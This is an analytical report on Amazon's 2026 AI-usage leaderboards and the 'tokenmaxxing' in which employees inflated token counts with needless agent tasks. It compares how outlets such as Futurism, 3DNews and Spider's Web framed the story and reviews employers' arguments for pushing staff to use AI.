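# Employer mandates to use AI and the worker backlash, as told through the Amazon leaderboard story of May 2026

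## What was reported about Amazon's AI-usage rankings

An AI-use mandate is an employer's requirement that staff use AI tools in their work, whether or not it comes with a usage target or a penalty. By the spring of 2026, several large technology companies were pressing employees to use these tools, some through instructions and others through targets and rankings. Amazon became a much-cited example that May, when the Financial Times reported that some of its employees were giving AI tools pointless tasks to raise their scores on internal usage rankings. Other outlets retold the report as a story about forced AI use, wasted money or foolish measurement. Short summaries can easily omit details needed to judge these interpretations, and a few of those details have not been reported at all.

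### Tokens, agents and tokenmaxxing

AI language models read and write text in tokens. A token is roughly a fragment of a word, according to The Star's *More! More! More! Tech workers max out their AI use* (2026), and AI companies bill by the token. The article reports that in one week of March 2026 an engineer at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, put 210 billion tokens through the company's models, enough text to fill Wikipedia 33 times. It also reports that one user of Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, ran up a bill of more than $150,000 in a month.

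Token use climbed sharply across the industry in 2026, and Mint, an Indian business newspaper, attributed much of the rise to AI agents. An agent is an AI program that carries out tasks in other software on a user's behalf, often for long periods and with little supervision. It uses tokens as it reads files, plans its steps and writes commands, so an employee can start an agent and add to a token count while doing something else.

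Tokenmaxxing, a term that borrows the internet slang suffix "-maxxing", means running up token use as a goal in itself, often to look good on a usage ranking. The practice had already come to light at Meta, where an employee had built an internal leaderboard of AI use called Claudeonomics. It covered about 85,000 workers and recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to Roytburg (2026), *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, in Fortune magazine. Meta stopped the ranking in April after press reports about it, according to *Too much tokenmaxxing?* on the German technology news site heise online.

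Roytburg connected the problem to Goodhart's law, the idea that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. An employer may be able to tell from token counts who is trying out the tools while nobody cares about the counts, but once colleagues and managers can compare scores, the easiest way to raise one is to waste tokens.

### The report of 12 May

In its first report, published on 12 May 2026, the Financial Times said that Amazon's target was weekly AI use by more than 80% of its developers. Earlier in the year, the company had also started to track token consumption on internal leaderboards. *Amazon Workers Say Pressure Leads to Needless AI Use* (2026), a same-day summary on the payments-industry news site PYMNTS, notes that Amazon calls them dashboards.

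The target and the token rankings create different incentives. The 80% target is for the share of a group that uses AI, and the summaries mention no minimum amount for any individual developer. If Amazon counts only who used AI in a given week, a developer who already uses it doesn't raise the total by using ten times as much. A ranking by tokens rewards that extra use.

MeshClaw, which some staff reportedly used for needless tasks, is an in-house Amazon tool for creating AI agents that connect to employees' workplace software and act for them. The agents can start code deployments (putting new versions of a program into service), sort email and work in applications such as the messaging service Slack. Three people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Amazon had begun to roll the tool out only in the preceding weeks, according to *Amazon employees giving AI 'unnecessary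 tasks' to inflate token use* in National Technology News.

The central allegation rests on what some employees told the newspaper about their colleagues. They said co-workers were using MeshClaw to automate unnecessary activity and so increase their token consumption, which they attributed to company pressure to adopt AI. "There is just so much pressure to use these tools," one said. PYMNTS made it clear that these employees were describing other people, but in The Decoder's shorter summary, *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, only the wording of a quotation shows this. The distinction affects the weight of the evidence, because someone who sees a colleague running an agent may not know whether the task had a purpose. None of the summaries describes a particular needless task.

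Amazon had told staff that token statistics would not count in performance evaluations. Several employees believed that managers were watching the figures anyway, and one said, "Managers are looking at it." According to Human Resources Director's *Amazon workers are gaming the AI leaderboard. HR built it*, the fullest summary of the report, all staff could at first see team-wide statistics, but later only employees and their managers could. Managers therefore had access to the numbers, and the employees' suspicion was reasonable to that extent. The May report includes employees' belief that managers used the numbers to judge someone's work, but no documented case. Roytburg, writing the same day, found it unclear whether high usage earned anyone at Amazon much beyond "brownie points".

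Amazon told PYMNTS that it had no central mandate for teams to use AI tools. It said that it tracks tokens to understand cost and efficiency, and does not encourage using them to measure developers' performance. It added that a small team had developed MeshClaw to automate repetitive work and free employees for larger problems.

Some employees also worried about MeshClaw's security. An agent with permission to act for its user can do damage, and one employee told the Financial Times that the tool's default security posture "terrifies me". Human Resources Director, a trade publication for personnel managers, linked this risk to tokenmaxxing, because an agent given a pointless task still acts in real systems and may deploy code or send email that nobody needed. The publication based this on how the tool works and cited no incident.

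### The closure of Kirorank

Little more than two weeks later, Amazon shut down Kirorank (some outlets write KiroRank), a ranking that scored employees by their activity on Kiro, the AI coding tool it had introduced in July 2025. Kiro generates software from instructions in plain English, and Amazon had been promoting it to staff for months. The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) reported on an internal memo that made Kiro the company's recommended AI coding tool. Dave Treadwell, one of the two senior vice-presidents who signed the memo, later explained to staff what had gone wrong with the ranking.

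According to Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* (2026), Kirorank was linked to PhoneTool, Amazon's internal staff directory, and let employees earn PhoneTool awards, which are badges that appear beside a person's name.

The Financial Times reported the closure on 28 May. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff had learned of it that week, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. Fortune's later article, *'We may be flying blind'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), dates the shutdown to 29 May, a day after the Financial Times report. This small discrepancy makes "late May" safer than any exact day.

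Treadwell told employees that week that the leaderboard had begun with "good intentions" but had raised Amazon's costs because workers had inflated their token consumption. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," he said. In a longer version of the quote printed by Mint, he also asked staff to use it to innovate and to work on customer and business problems. *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that Amazon gave engineers the same advice in guidelines dated 27 October 2026. By the time it closed the leaderboard, Amazon was also using another internal measure, "normalised deployments", which The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* describes as AI-generated code that is actually useful.

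Amazon gave its staff another explanation in a written internal announcement. By 3 June the technology news site 404 Media had published an article based on the announcement and on interviews with employees. Amazon presented the closure as the end of a successful project. It said the dashboard and badges were meant to raise awareness of what AI could do for development work, and that the goal had been met because so many people now knew the tools. A spokesperson told the press that a group of employees had recently built the ranking, that it was a beta version, and that it "was not a formal or approved tool".

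Several employees told 404 Media that they suspected other reasons: the leaderboard was easy to cheat, and it encouraged wasteful and expensive use of AI. Some admitted to cheating. This makes the 404 Media report stronger evidence than the May report that tokenmaxxing happened at Amazon, since these people were describing their own conduct and had little to gain by inventing it. They were still anonymous, however, and 404 Media withheld the details of their methods to protect them. *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (Tech Newsday, 2026) relayed the general idea that a worker could automate prompts to generate large amounts of AI activity unrelated to the job.

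One employee's theory was that management wanted to stop rewarding overconsumption, and Treadwell had likewise told staff that padded token use was costing the company money. The written announcement, as the outlets quote it, doesn't mention cost, so on its own it would have given staff an incomplete account. Amazon's explanations can all be true, since a dashboard that a few employees built as an experiment could have spread awareness of Kiro and also become expensive. Kirorank was described as unapproved, but it awarded badges in the company directory, and an employee who saw them there could easily have thought that Amazon endorsed the ranking.

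One of the people who cheated did so after hearing in a performance review that they were not using AI enough. This is the closest the reporting comes to linking AI use to an employee's evaluation at Amazon. It is one anonymous account, and it does not show that Amazon broke its assurance about token statistics, because a manager can judge someone's AI use without opening a dashboard. If the account is accurate, it shows that AI use could come up in a review, as the employees in the May report had feared.

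Some employees were motivated by enjoyment and competition as well as fear. The same employee described working out how to maximise the volume as "the most fun I've had at work". Another said many comments under the shutdown announcement asked for the leaderboard to come back. In the May report, an employee had also called some colleagues "very competitive" about the figures.

### Was Kirorank the ranking in the first report?

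Later accounts often treat the 80% target and the leaderboard as one initiative. In October, for example, Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) said that Amazon set the target in May, then ranked each developer's token consumption, and scrapped the initiative within the month. But the tracking began earlier in the year, the target was already in place when the Financial Times wrote about it on 12 May, and the reports of Kirorank's closure do not mention Amazon dropping the target.

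No source establishes that the leaderboards in the first report and Kirorank were the same, and some details suggest they were not. The first report concerned team-wide token statistics that, by then, only employees and their managers could see. Kirorank ranked individuals and, according to employees, was open to people across the company. Amazon's spokesperson called it "one of the internal dashboards", which implies there were others. Amazon also told Fortune that only some employees had used it, whereas the summaries of the May report say the company itself had set up token tracking.

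The two Financial Times reports do, however, describe very similar behaviour. In the second, as summarised by heise online and others, employees assigned needless tasks to AI agents to climb Kirorank. The software may explain the overlap. Amazon later released MeshClaw publicly as Kiro Crew, and Kiro, the Amazon business behind the coding tool, explained in the launch announcement that three employees had built MeshClaw on top of Kiro's command-line program. Tokens spent through MeshClaw may therefore have counted as Kiro activity too, so one pointless task could have raised an employee's score in two places. This is an inference, since no outlet has reported how Kirorank did its counting. MeshClaw would in any case have suited employees trying to raise their scores. Some users of the public version complain that it uses tokens much faster than Kiro's command-line program does, according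 to InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026).

### How many employees took part

Nobody has reported how many employees cheated. The Financial Times cited "some" employees who described what their colleagues were doing, and 404 Media cited "some" who admitted to cheating, one of whom doubted they were the only one. "Some" could mean a few dozen people or several thousand.

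The only large figure in the coverage came from Amazon, which said in August 2026 that more than 39,000 of its staff had adopted MeshClaw. The Stack, a technology news site, published it alongside a reminder of the May report. The figure counts everyone who took up the tool, including those who used it to investigate faults or prepare a morning briefing, so it doesn't show how many employees were tokenmaxxing. It isn't an upper limit either, because employees could inflate their Kirorank scores by automating prompts without MeshClaw.

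Treadwell said that padded token use had made Kirorank expensive for Amazon, but none of the outlets says how much it cost or what share of the company's token use was pointless. They also don't report whether Amazon disciplined anyone for the padding, or whether a high rank ever helped an employee's career.

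## How Futurism, 3DNews, Spider's Web and others told the story

Much of the Amazon story was unreported, so the outlets that retold it had a good deal of freedom to decide what it was about. Three technology sites retold the Financial Times's report. The American site Futurism told it as a story about employers forcing AI on their staff. The Russian site 3DNews wrote about AI use for the sake of appearances, and the Polish site Spider's Web wrote about managers who chose a foolish measure.

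The communication scholar Robert Entman offered a way to compare such accounts in *Framing* (1993). He said a writer frames a story by selecting parts of what happened and making them prominent, in a way that promotes a view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. A frame doesn't need all four, and news stories often leave out the remedy. Two writers can report the same facts accurately and still leave their readers angry with different people.

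Apart from differences in framing, some retellings got facts wrong. They can be checked against the Financial Times report of 12 May, *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*, which is short and fairly restrained. It presented needless AI activity as the problem and pressure from the company as the cause. The newspaper linked that pressure to the technology industry's wish to show returns on its spending, and noted that Amazon expected about $200 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, mostly for AI and data centres. The sharpest judgement came from an employee, who said that tracking usage "creates perverse incentives". The report proposed no remedy and did not discuss individual quotas, dismissals or whether AI saves time.

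### Quotas, firings and stress in Futurism

Wilkins, in *Amazon Employees Forced to Hit Quotas on AI Use*, began with office work in general and reached Amazon only in the third paragraph. Wilkins wrote that employees increasingly complain that AI adds stress and saves no time on productive tasks. To justify what they spend on AI contracts, many employers have responded by making AI use compulsory, and some have fired people who refused. The article then gives Amazon's staff, who have quotas to meet, as the example.

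Told in this order, three separate claims become a chain of cause and effect. The tools don't help and workers complain, so employers who have already paid for the tools require workers to use them, and the workers fake it. Faking then looks like a sensible response to an unreasonable demand, and employers get the blame. But the evidence from Amazon concerns only the last step, the faking. Wilkins didn't name anyone Amazon had fired for avoiding AI, and gave no Amazon figure for time saved. The article itself proposes no remedy, though in the line under Futurism's headline a worker recommends getting back at companies that judge people by "brain-dead metrics".

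None of the other retellings combines quotas, firings and stress. Wilkins probably took the general claims from stories Futurism had already run about other companies.

The most likely source for the firings is Wilkins's August 2025 article, *CEO Demands Employees Start Using AI, Fires Anyone Who Doesn't*. It reported that Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, gave software engineers until the end of the week to get started with AI coding assistants, called a Saturday meeting for those who hadn't, and fired the ones without a good excuse. The article also mentioned IgniteTech, a software company whose chief executive had cut most of the workforce. Fortune had covered IgniteTech a little earlier in *This CEO laid off nearly 80% of his staff* (Lichtenberg, 2025).

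The remark about firings therefore had some basis, though neither case involved Amazon. The motive Wilkins gave in the Amazon article, that employers fire people to justify heavy spending on AI, is harder to support. In the Coinbase article, Wilkins had argued nearly the opposite, calling the licence fees "a drop in the bucket" compared with Coinbase's revenue and concluding that Armstrong acted mainly out of ideology.

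The claim about time seems to go back to a survey of 5,000 white-collar workers by Section, an AI consulting firm. Landymore's *Workers Say AI Is Useless* covered what appears to be the same survey after the Wall Street Journal had highlighted it. A later Futurism article reported that 40% of rank-and-file workers thought AI saved them no time. The Amazon article then presented this large minority's view as a complaint of employees in general. Better evidence is needed to establish whether AI does save time.

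The claim about stress could have come from the same survey, in which workers were far more likely to call themselves anxious or overwhelmed about AI than excited, according to Slashdot's *CEOs Say AI is Making Work More Efficient*. It could also have come from Landymore's *AI Is Forcing Employees to Work Harder Than Ever*, which covers an analysis by the software company ActivTrak of the digital activity of more than 164,000 workers. ActivTrak compared the 180 days before people started using AI at work with the 180 days after, and found that their work had intensified. Activity logs can show that people are doing more, but they don't measure how people feel about it.

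Futurism had also reported a survey in which 54% of workers said they had avoided their company's in-house AI tools and done tasks themselves. This is consistent with employers issuing mandates because workers are reluctant to use AI, but a survey of workers can't establish employers' motives.

### The posts on Blind

Wilkins added some evidence that the Financial Times didn't have, from Blind, a message board whose members verify where they work. On 8 May, four days before the Financial Times report, an Amazon employee wrote there that they launched ten sub-agents whenever their project manager said something stupid. Sub-agents are helper agents that divide a job between them. When a Microsoft worker asked what that meant, the Amazon employee explained that they pasted in the Slack conversation history and told the sub-agents to analyse the manager.

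This is the most specific description of a pointless AI task in any of the coverage, and its date means the Financial Times report can't have prompted it. It is still weak evidence of tokenmaxxing. The employee boasted about burning tokens, but to mock a colleague, judging by the lines Wilkins quoted. Those lines include no mention of a ranking or a target. Nobody appears to have checked whether the employee did it.

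The line about "brain-dead metrics" came from someone at Snapchat, replying to another user, so it concerned the technology industry more broadly. Wilkins also found threads in which workers asked how to use more tokens and received plenty of advice, and concluded that the practice was "widespread — or at least, widely acknowledged". "Widely acknowledged" is the safer description, because people who join a discussion about wasting tokens are not a representative sample of any workforce.

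### Show and mismeasurement in 3DNews and Spider's Web

3DNews covered both Financial Times reports, and both times it treated the usage figures as a way to impress people higher up. On 12 May it described employees using AI needlessly just to have usage to report, attributed this to pressure from investors, and portrayed the employees as acting for selfish reasons. On 29 May, after Kirorank had closed, it wrote about AI use "for show".

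3DNews and Futurism agreed that the numbers meant little but disagreed about employees' motives for producing them. The Financial Times article contains material for both accounts. One employee complained about pressure, which suits a story about coercion, and another described colleagues as competitive, which suits a story about ambition. Neither remark shows which motive was more common, and one person could easily have had both.

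3DNews gave investors a larger role than the Financial Times did in the original story. The Financial Times wrote that companies wanted to demonstrate returns on vast spending commitments, presumably to investors. But it did not report that investors had asked for higher token counts, or that Amazon had shown them any.

*Chcieli zwiększyć użycie AI. Pracownicy znaleźli na to sposób* ("They wanted to increase AI use. Employees found a way around it"), Spider's Web's article on the closure of Kirorank, presents the ranking as Amazon's attempt to keep expensive tools from going unused, which then ran up costs. The writer blames ignorance, arguing that programming doesn't fit into simple tables. A programmer may write several hundred lines one day and spend the next removing a single error hidden deep in the system, and the second day may be worth far more even though it looks worse in the figures.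 In the writer's view, managers who count such work as they would count completed orders or processed returns have no idea what programmers do.

The argument about programming is good, but it applies less clearly to the people who made Kirorank. Amazon maintains that they were a group of employees. If so, they may have been programmers who understood the work well but failed to foresee how colleagues would treat a scoreboard. The criticism fits the 80% target better, since the Financial Times attributed that target to the company.

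Spider's Web also predicted that "normalised deployments", the other measure Amazon was using by then, would produce another cobra effect, in which an incentive worsens the problem it was meant to solve. In the story behind the name, a colonial government in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Token counts measure what goes into work. Deployments are closer to a measure of output, so inflating them should take more effort, though a developer might still split one change into several. The normalising might prevent that, but none of the outlets explains how Amazon does it.

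The forecast remains untested. No outlet has reported employees gaming the new measure. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that Amazon gave its engineers guidelines in October telling them to embrace AI but also to recognise when it doesn't help. Amazon evidently thought engineers still needed this advice five months after Kirorank closed. That could mean tokenmaxxing had continued, or only that the company was writing down a lesson it had already learned.

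Spider's Web attributes the new measurement to software from a firm named Metrika, which appears to be a mistake. No other account mentions such a firm, but heise online calls normalised deployments a "metric" (*metryka* in Polish), so the company may be the result of a translation error.

### Investors, personnel departments and rebels

Fortune's first article focused mainly on what the story meant for investors. Roytburg pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all have large stakes in the technology they are urging their employees to use, and that gains on Amazon's stake in Anthropic had supplied nearly half of Amazon's recent profits. Together with Alphabet, Google's parent company, they were on course for almost $700 billion in capital expenditure in 2026, up from just under $400 billion the year before. With spending at that level, employees running pointless tasks raise an awkward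 question about how much of the demand for AI the industry is creating for itself.

The article's answer is fairly reassuring. Roytburg interviewed Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, who thought Amazon's incentives were unhealthy and worried about "circular activity", in which technology companies invest in their own suppliers and customers. But Luria noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking in money at a combined rate of more than $70 billion a year, which he regarded as real economic activity. He didn't believe the largest technology companies accounted for an outsized share of it.

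The French technology site Clubic was more worried. Its article *Amazon fixe des objectifs d'usage de l'IA* ("Amazon sets AI-use goals") argues that developers' internal use feeds into the demand forecasts behind orders for chips, memory and electricity, so padded usage distorts those forecasts. This could happen in principle, but Clubic didn't estimate how much of Amazon's traffic was padding, and without an estimate it's impossible to tell whether the forecasts would be noticeably off.

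Human Resources Director blamed its own readers. Under a May headline ending "HR built it", it argued that weekly targets, visible rankings and mixed signals about performance reviews are choices about managing people. It compared Amazon with Wells Fargo, the American bank whose staff, under aggressive sales targets, opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. It also offered the fullest remedy of these outlets, advising employers to measure the value of the work rather than the amount of AI in it, to tell employees why the company is introducing AI, and to ask what a leaderboard has taught them about the company's priorities before taking it down.

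This article comes nearest to Futurism's combination of claims. It cites Amazon's target alongside a survey in which 59% of executives said they would replace workers who resist AI, and adds that even at companies where AI saves time, rework takes up about 37% of the time saved. It argues that an employee in that position is responding to a threat. But the survey doesn't show that executives have actually dismissed anyone, and rework cancels only part of the time saved. The article also doesn't claim that AI makes workers more stressed, although it mentions "competitive anxiety".

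In Poland, Telepolis' *Amazon ma nowy problem. Pracownicy zaczęli się buntować* ("Amazon has a new problem. Employees have begun to rebel") treated the padding as a revolt against being forced to use something good. "Rebel" is a strange word for people trying to climb a company ranking. Employees who run needless tasks may resent the measure, but they are giving the company the number it appears to want. Rebels would more likely refuse to use the tools, and the Financial Times report describes nothing like that, apart from one employee who didn't trust MeshClaw to act unsupervised.

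Despite the padding, Telepolis accepted that companies really are adopting AI. It said adoption may be a lasting trend even if usage intensity, or how much each user consumes, is easy to manipulate, particularly when employees know that someone is comparing them. As an example of intensity, it cited an internal Disney dashboard that reportedly showed one user calling on Anthropic's chatbot Claude 460,000 times in nine days.

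Coverage of Kirorank's closure often focused on money. Business Insider's *Amazon Shuts Down AI Leaderboard After Employee ‘Tokenmaxxing’* (2026) presented it as a sign that large companies were pulling back from freewheeling AI spending, and heise online discussed it alongside Uber, which had used up its 2026 token budget in the first four months of the year. The table omits these shorter pieces and compares the six more detailed framings. A dash marks a part that is not prominent in an outlet's coverage.

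| Outlet | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkins, Futurism | Compulsory use of AI that adds stress and saves no time | Employers want to justify their spending | Employers are at fault, and workers may hit back | – |
| 3DNews | Idle use of AI, for reporting and for show | Pressure from investors | Employees act for selfish ends | – |
| Spider's Web | A ranking that produced waste | Managers don't understand programming | Managers are incompetent | – |
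| Roytburg, Fortune | Staff run up AI use at companies with a financial stake in it | Rewards for using more | The arrangement is unhealthy | – |
| Human Resources Director | Figures that show use and not value | Targets, rankings and mixed signals | Personnel managers are responsible, without malice | Measure value and explain the purpose of AI |
| Telepolis | Staff inflate their usage figures | AI imposed from above | Forcing people doesn't work | – |

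Most of these accounts are factually compatible. Amazon could have faced pressure to show results and passed it on to staff through a badly chosen metric, which employees then inflated partly out of fear and partly for fun. The accounts' judgements of the workers are harder to reconcile, because Futurism's sympathy depends on the workers having had little choice, while 3DNews's portrayal of them as selfish implies they had some.

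### What changed in the retelling

The most consequential change was from unnecessary tasks to personal ones. The Financial Times wrote of "non-essential tasks" and "additional, unnecessary AI activity". In Futurism, Wilkins repeatedly used the phrase "personal tasks" and attributed it to the staff the newspaper had interviewed, but the newspaper's published report does not mention personal tasks. A personal task, such as planning a holiday, is useful to the employee but has nothing to do with the job. An unnecessary task, such as having an agent summarise documents that nobody will read, may look exactly like work but serves only to raise a score. Futurism's version portrays the employees as running their own errands on company time, which is odd given the article's sympathy for them.

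Futurism also turned a group target into a personal quota. Wilkins wrote that Amazon had introduced "employee-specific AI usage targets" to reach its 80% goal, which the original story doesn't say. Two other outlets described the target as a requirement. Clubic wrote that more than 80% of developers must use an AI tool every week. *Il paradosso dell'AI dentro Amazon* ("The paradox of AI inside Amazon"), on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, says 80% of developers are already under an obligation to use AI. Neither article explains how a requirement could apply to only some of the developers.

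The strongest accusation against Amazon came from the technology site TechSpot. Maruccia's *Amazon employees are inflating AI usage to top leaderboards and impress managers* opened with an "editor's take" that, citing internal sources, accused Amazon of questionable accounting and of "actively encouraging employees to inflate usage metrics". The Financial Times' sources described pressure to use AI, which can lead people to inflate figures even if nobody wants them to. One source told the newspaper that Amazon discouraged managers from judging performance by token use. Treadwell's later complaint about the cost of the padding also makes little sense if the company had asked for it.

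Maruccia also reported that managers were informally taking token use into account. In the original, staff only believed that managers were watching the figures. Clubic made a similar change when it wrote that employees saw their managers doing the opposite of what Amazon had promised.

Two retellings made the sourcing look stronger than it was. The newspaper cited "three people familiar with the matter" for the wide deployment of MeshClaw in recent weeks, but only "some employees", without a number, for the needless tasks. Maruccia wrote that three Amazon employees had said the usage figures were probably inflated, and Punto Informatico also attributed the needless tasks to three sources. A reader of either would think that three people had made the central allegation. The number may have been higher or lower, and the three people who confirmed the rollout may not have said anything about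 needless tasks.

The Cool Down, an American environmental news site, presented MeshClaw as a rogue tool built to waste tokens. Some people used it that way, but that was not its purpose. The Financial Times reported that Amazon was deploying it widely, that internal documents showed more than three dozen employees had worked on it, and that a company memo promoted it for monitoring deployments during meetings and sorting email overnight. Kiro later credited three employees with building it, who may have started the project before others joined.

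Several smaller additions also lack any basis in the original:

- TechRadar's *Amazon workers are apparently 'tokenmaxxing' AI platforms to hit arbitrary usage targets* describes "unwilling workers" and relatively slow adoption. The Financial Times gave Amazon's target but no figure for how many developers were already using AI, so the speed of adoption is unknown.
- Telepolis wrote that staff were inflating their use of tokens allotted to them from above. That would suggest a budget that people feel they must use up. The newspaper described the tracking of consumption and mentioned no allotments.
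- Punto Informatico added incentives for employees who follow the guidelines, and gave the tool's eventual purpose as another round of layoffs. The original has neither.
- Human Resources Director wrote that Amazon had spent $200 billion in 2026 to make AI central to how its employees work. The figure was a forecast of the company's entire capital expenditure for the year.

Of these changes, personal errands make the workers look worse, individual quotas and encouraged cheating make Amazon look worse, and a rogue tool would make Amazon look merely careless. Not every outlet made them. The Decoder and PYMNTS kept their short, quick retellings accurate by using the newspaper's wording for the tasks and the target. PYMNTS also obtained a separate statement from Amazon.

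### How many independent sources there are

About a dozen outlets, writing in at least six languages, retold one or both of the Financial Times reports. Most added no reporting about Amazon, so their number doesn't show how strong the evidence is. The evidence for what happened inside the company comes from Amazon's own statements and from two newsrooms that interviewed people with direct knowledge, the Financial Times and 404 Media.

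The Financial Times also drew on internal documents for its first report. For its second, it drew on people who had heard Treadwell speak, according to Human Resources Director. Amazon gave statements to several outlets, including PYMNTS and Business Insider, but these don't corroborate one another because they all come from one company with an interest in how the story came out.

A few other articles added small amounts of original material. Wilkins quoted two posters on Blind, whose accounts are first-hand if genuine, though only one of them worked at Amazon. Roytburg interviewed Luria, who gave an outside opinion but no new facts about the company's staff. Clubic mentioned Clarity, a system that gathers usage data from across Amazon, and cited earlier reporting on it by The Information, a technology news site. The Information would be a third newsroom with its own reporting, but on the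 tracking rather than the padding.

The central claim, that some employees ran needless tasks to raise their scores, has decent support. Some employees said colleagues did this, others admitted doing it themselves, and Treadwell, a senior vice-president, complained about the bill. The employees spoke anonymously, so some of them may have talked to both newsrooms, but Treadwell's remarks came from management and reflected badly on the company. There is no comparable support for the claims about personal errands, Amazon encouraging the inflation, or MeshClaw being a device for wasting tokens.

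## The employers' case for pushing staff to use AI

Futurism and 3DNews wrote that employers push staff to use AI because they need to justify their spending or satisfy investors. People who favour the pressure argue instead that most employees won't change how they work without it, that the heaviest users of AI gain the most, and that a company that waits will lose ground to one that doesn't. Their case is stronger than the Amazon leaderboard makes it look, but it justifies less pressure than some of them want.

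### Changing habits

Gil Luria, the D.A. Davidson analyst, had no doubt that AI tools could make everyone more productive. He thought the hurdle was diffusion, the spread of a technology from early users to everyone else. "Humans are rigid in how they do things," he told Roytburg, and without an incentive to try something new "most of us won't". This is plausible because someone who already has a workable way of doing a job will be slower and make more mistakes at first with a new tool, and may wait weeks for the benefit.

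A ranking is an inexpensive incentive, and some investors and executives openly defend using one. Infobae's *Amazon le pidió a sus ingenieros que dejen de usar tanta IA* (2026) ("Amazon asked its engineers to stop using so much AI") cites two who spoke to the Wall Street Journal in April. Sonya Huang, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, which has its own ranking, thought everyone should be tokenmaxxing. She admitted that the metric was imperfect but liked that it made adoption a game. May Habib, chief executive of the AI company Writer, called the practice existential for her firm, where one employee used almost 11 billion tokens in March, worth more than $50,000. Habib acknowledged that staff could manipulate the metric and that some of the use was worthless, but she was fine with that.

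Habib's view makes sense if employees learn from the waste. An employee who sets an agent a silly task still finds out how to start one and what it gets wrong. But the employee learns very little from the thousandth silly task, which costs as much as the first. The newsletter Engineering Leadership reports that Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of the software company Databricks, had the engineering team applaud a colleague for using more than $7,000 worth of tokens in two weeks. Ghodsi said the goal was to encourage everyone to start using the tools, but the applause was for heavy use.

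Luria warned against this kind of incentive in the same interview. "You get the behavior that you create the incentive for," he said, and people who are told they will succeed by using more of a resource will use more of it. His point about habits therefore supports rewarding people for trying AI, or for finding a good use for it, but not for using as much of it as they can. Brian Elliott, chief executive of the software company Blitzy, compared tokenmaxxing to measuring sales revenue by the number of cold calls.

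Habit doesn't explain every employee's reluctance to use AI, because some have tried it on their own work and found that it doesn't help. An incentive based on usage pushes them just as hard as it pushes colleagues who never tried it.

### The gains of heavy users

Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens but was "5x to 10x more productive". Bosworth called this "easy money" and said to keep doing it, with no limit (Munis, 2026).

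If the figures are right, the spending more than pays for itself. An engineer whose tokens cost as much as their salary costs twice as much as before. If their output rises fivefold, each unit of work costs 40% of what it did, and if it rises tenfold, 20%. Meta would break even if the engineer's output doubled.

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, imagined giving every engineer an annual token budget worth about half their base pay, on top of their salary, "so that they could be amplified 10 times". Days later he suggested something closer to a minimum, saying he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 didn't use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. He called this a thought experiment, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he'd be "deeply alarmed"*, and compared such an engineer to a chip designer who insists on paper and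 pencil instead of design software. Munis notes that Huang didn't explain why the share should be half. At that level of spending, output would have to rise by more than 50% to pay for the tokens.

Bosworth's example is one person, whom he described as his best engineer. In that remark, he didn't say how he measured productivity, or whether he was comparing the engineer with colleagues or with the engineer's own earlier work. If he meant colleagues, much of the difference may have existed before AI. An average engineer with the same budget might gain far less. "No limit" also makes sense only if the next thousand dollars of tokens does about as much good as the last thousand, and an impressive total can't show that. Huang's analogy has a similar gap, since a company can expect chip designers to use design software without setting a minimum amount of use.

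McLaren Stanley, a senior principal engineer at Amazon, said that in pilot projects across several teams the number of software releases put into production rose 4.5-fold on average, according to InfoCom's *McLaren Stanley (Amazon): Η AI δεν αντικαθιστά τους προγραμματιστές* (2026) ("AI does not replace programmers"). A promotional text on a University of Hong Kong site, HKU SPACE's *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development*, gives the same multiple as a gain in productivity. But a team can release more often without becoming more productive if it makes each release smaller.

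The text also describes six engineers at Amazon Bedrock, the company's service for building on AI models, who delivered a project in 76 days that had been scoped for 30 developers over 12 to 18 months. That is about 15 developer-months of work, against a planned 360 to 540, which is 24 to 36 times as much. Bad planning alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap. But the planned figure is an estimate, and nobody ran the project the old way to check it.

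### The cost of waiting

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has made the competitive argument to shareholders. Jacobs reported in *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* that Jassy promised "big returns" to companies that use generative AI for productivity and called for faster work to stop competitors gaining ground. His best example was software upgrades. With Amazon's AI assistant, the average time to upgrade an application fell from 50 developer days to a few hours, and Jassy put the total saving at 4,500 developer-years.

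In June 2025 Jassy applied much the same reasoning to individuals, writing in a companywide email quoted by Fortune (2025) that people who embraced the change would be "well-positioned to have high impact". He also said he expected AI to shrink Amazon's corporate workforce. Together, the two statements gave employees a strong incentive to use AI, even without a quota.

Yet a company can use a lot of AI and still fall behind. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said in May 2026 that higher token use had yet to translate into useful consumer features, Tom's Hardware reported. Shopify's chief executive, Toby Lütke, who had earlier told staff that embracing AI was a baseline expectation, complained in September of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that create extra review work for colleagues, according to Osmonbekov.

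OraCore's *Amazon’s AI push is creating internal duplication* describes a February memo, obtained by Business Insider, from a team that oversees AI tools in Amazon's retail business. "AI is making our tool duplication problem worse," the team wrote. Engineers who could build a working app in minutes were less likely to check whether one already existed, and they were creating duplicates faster and cleaning up fewer.

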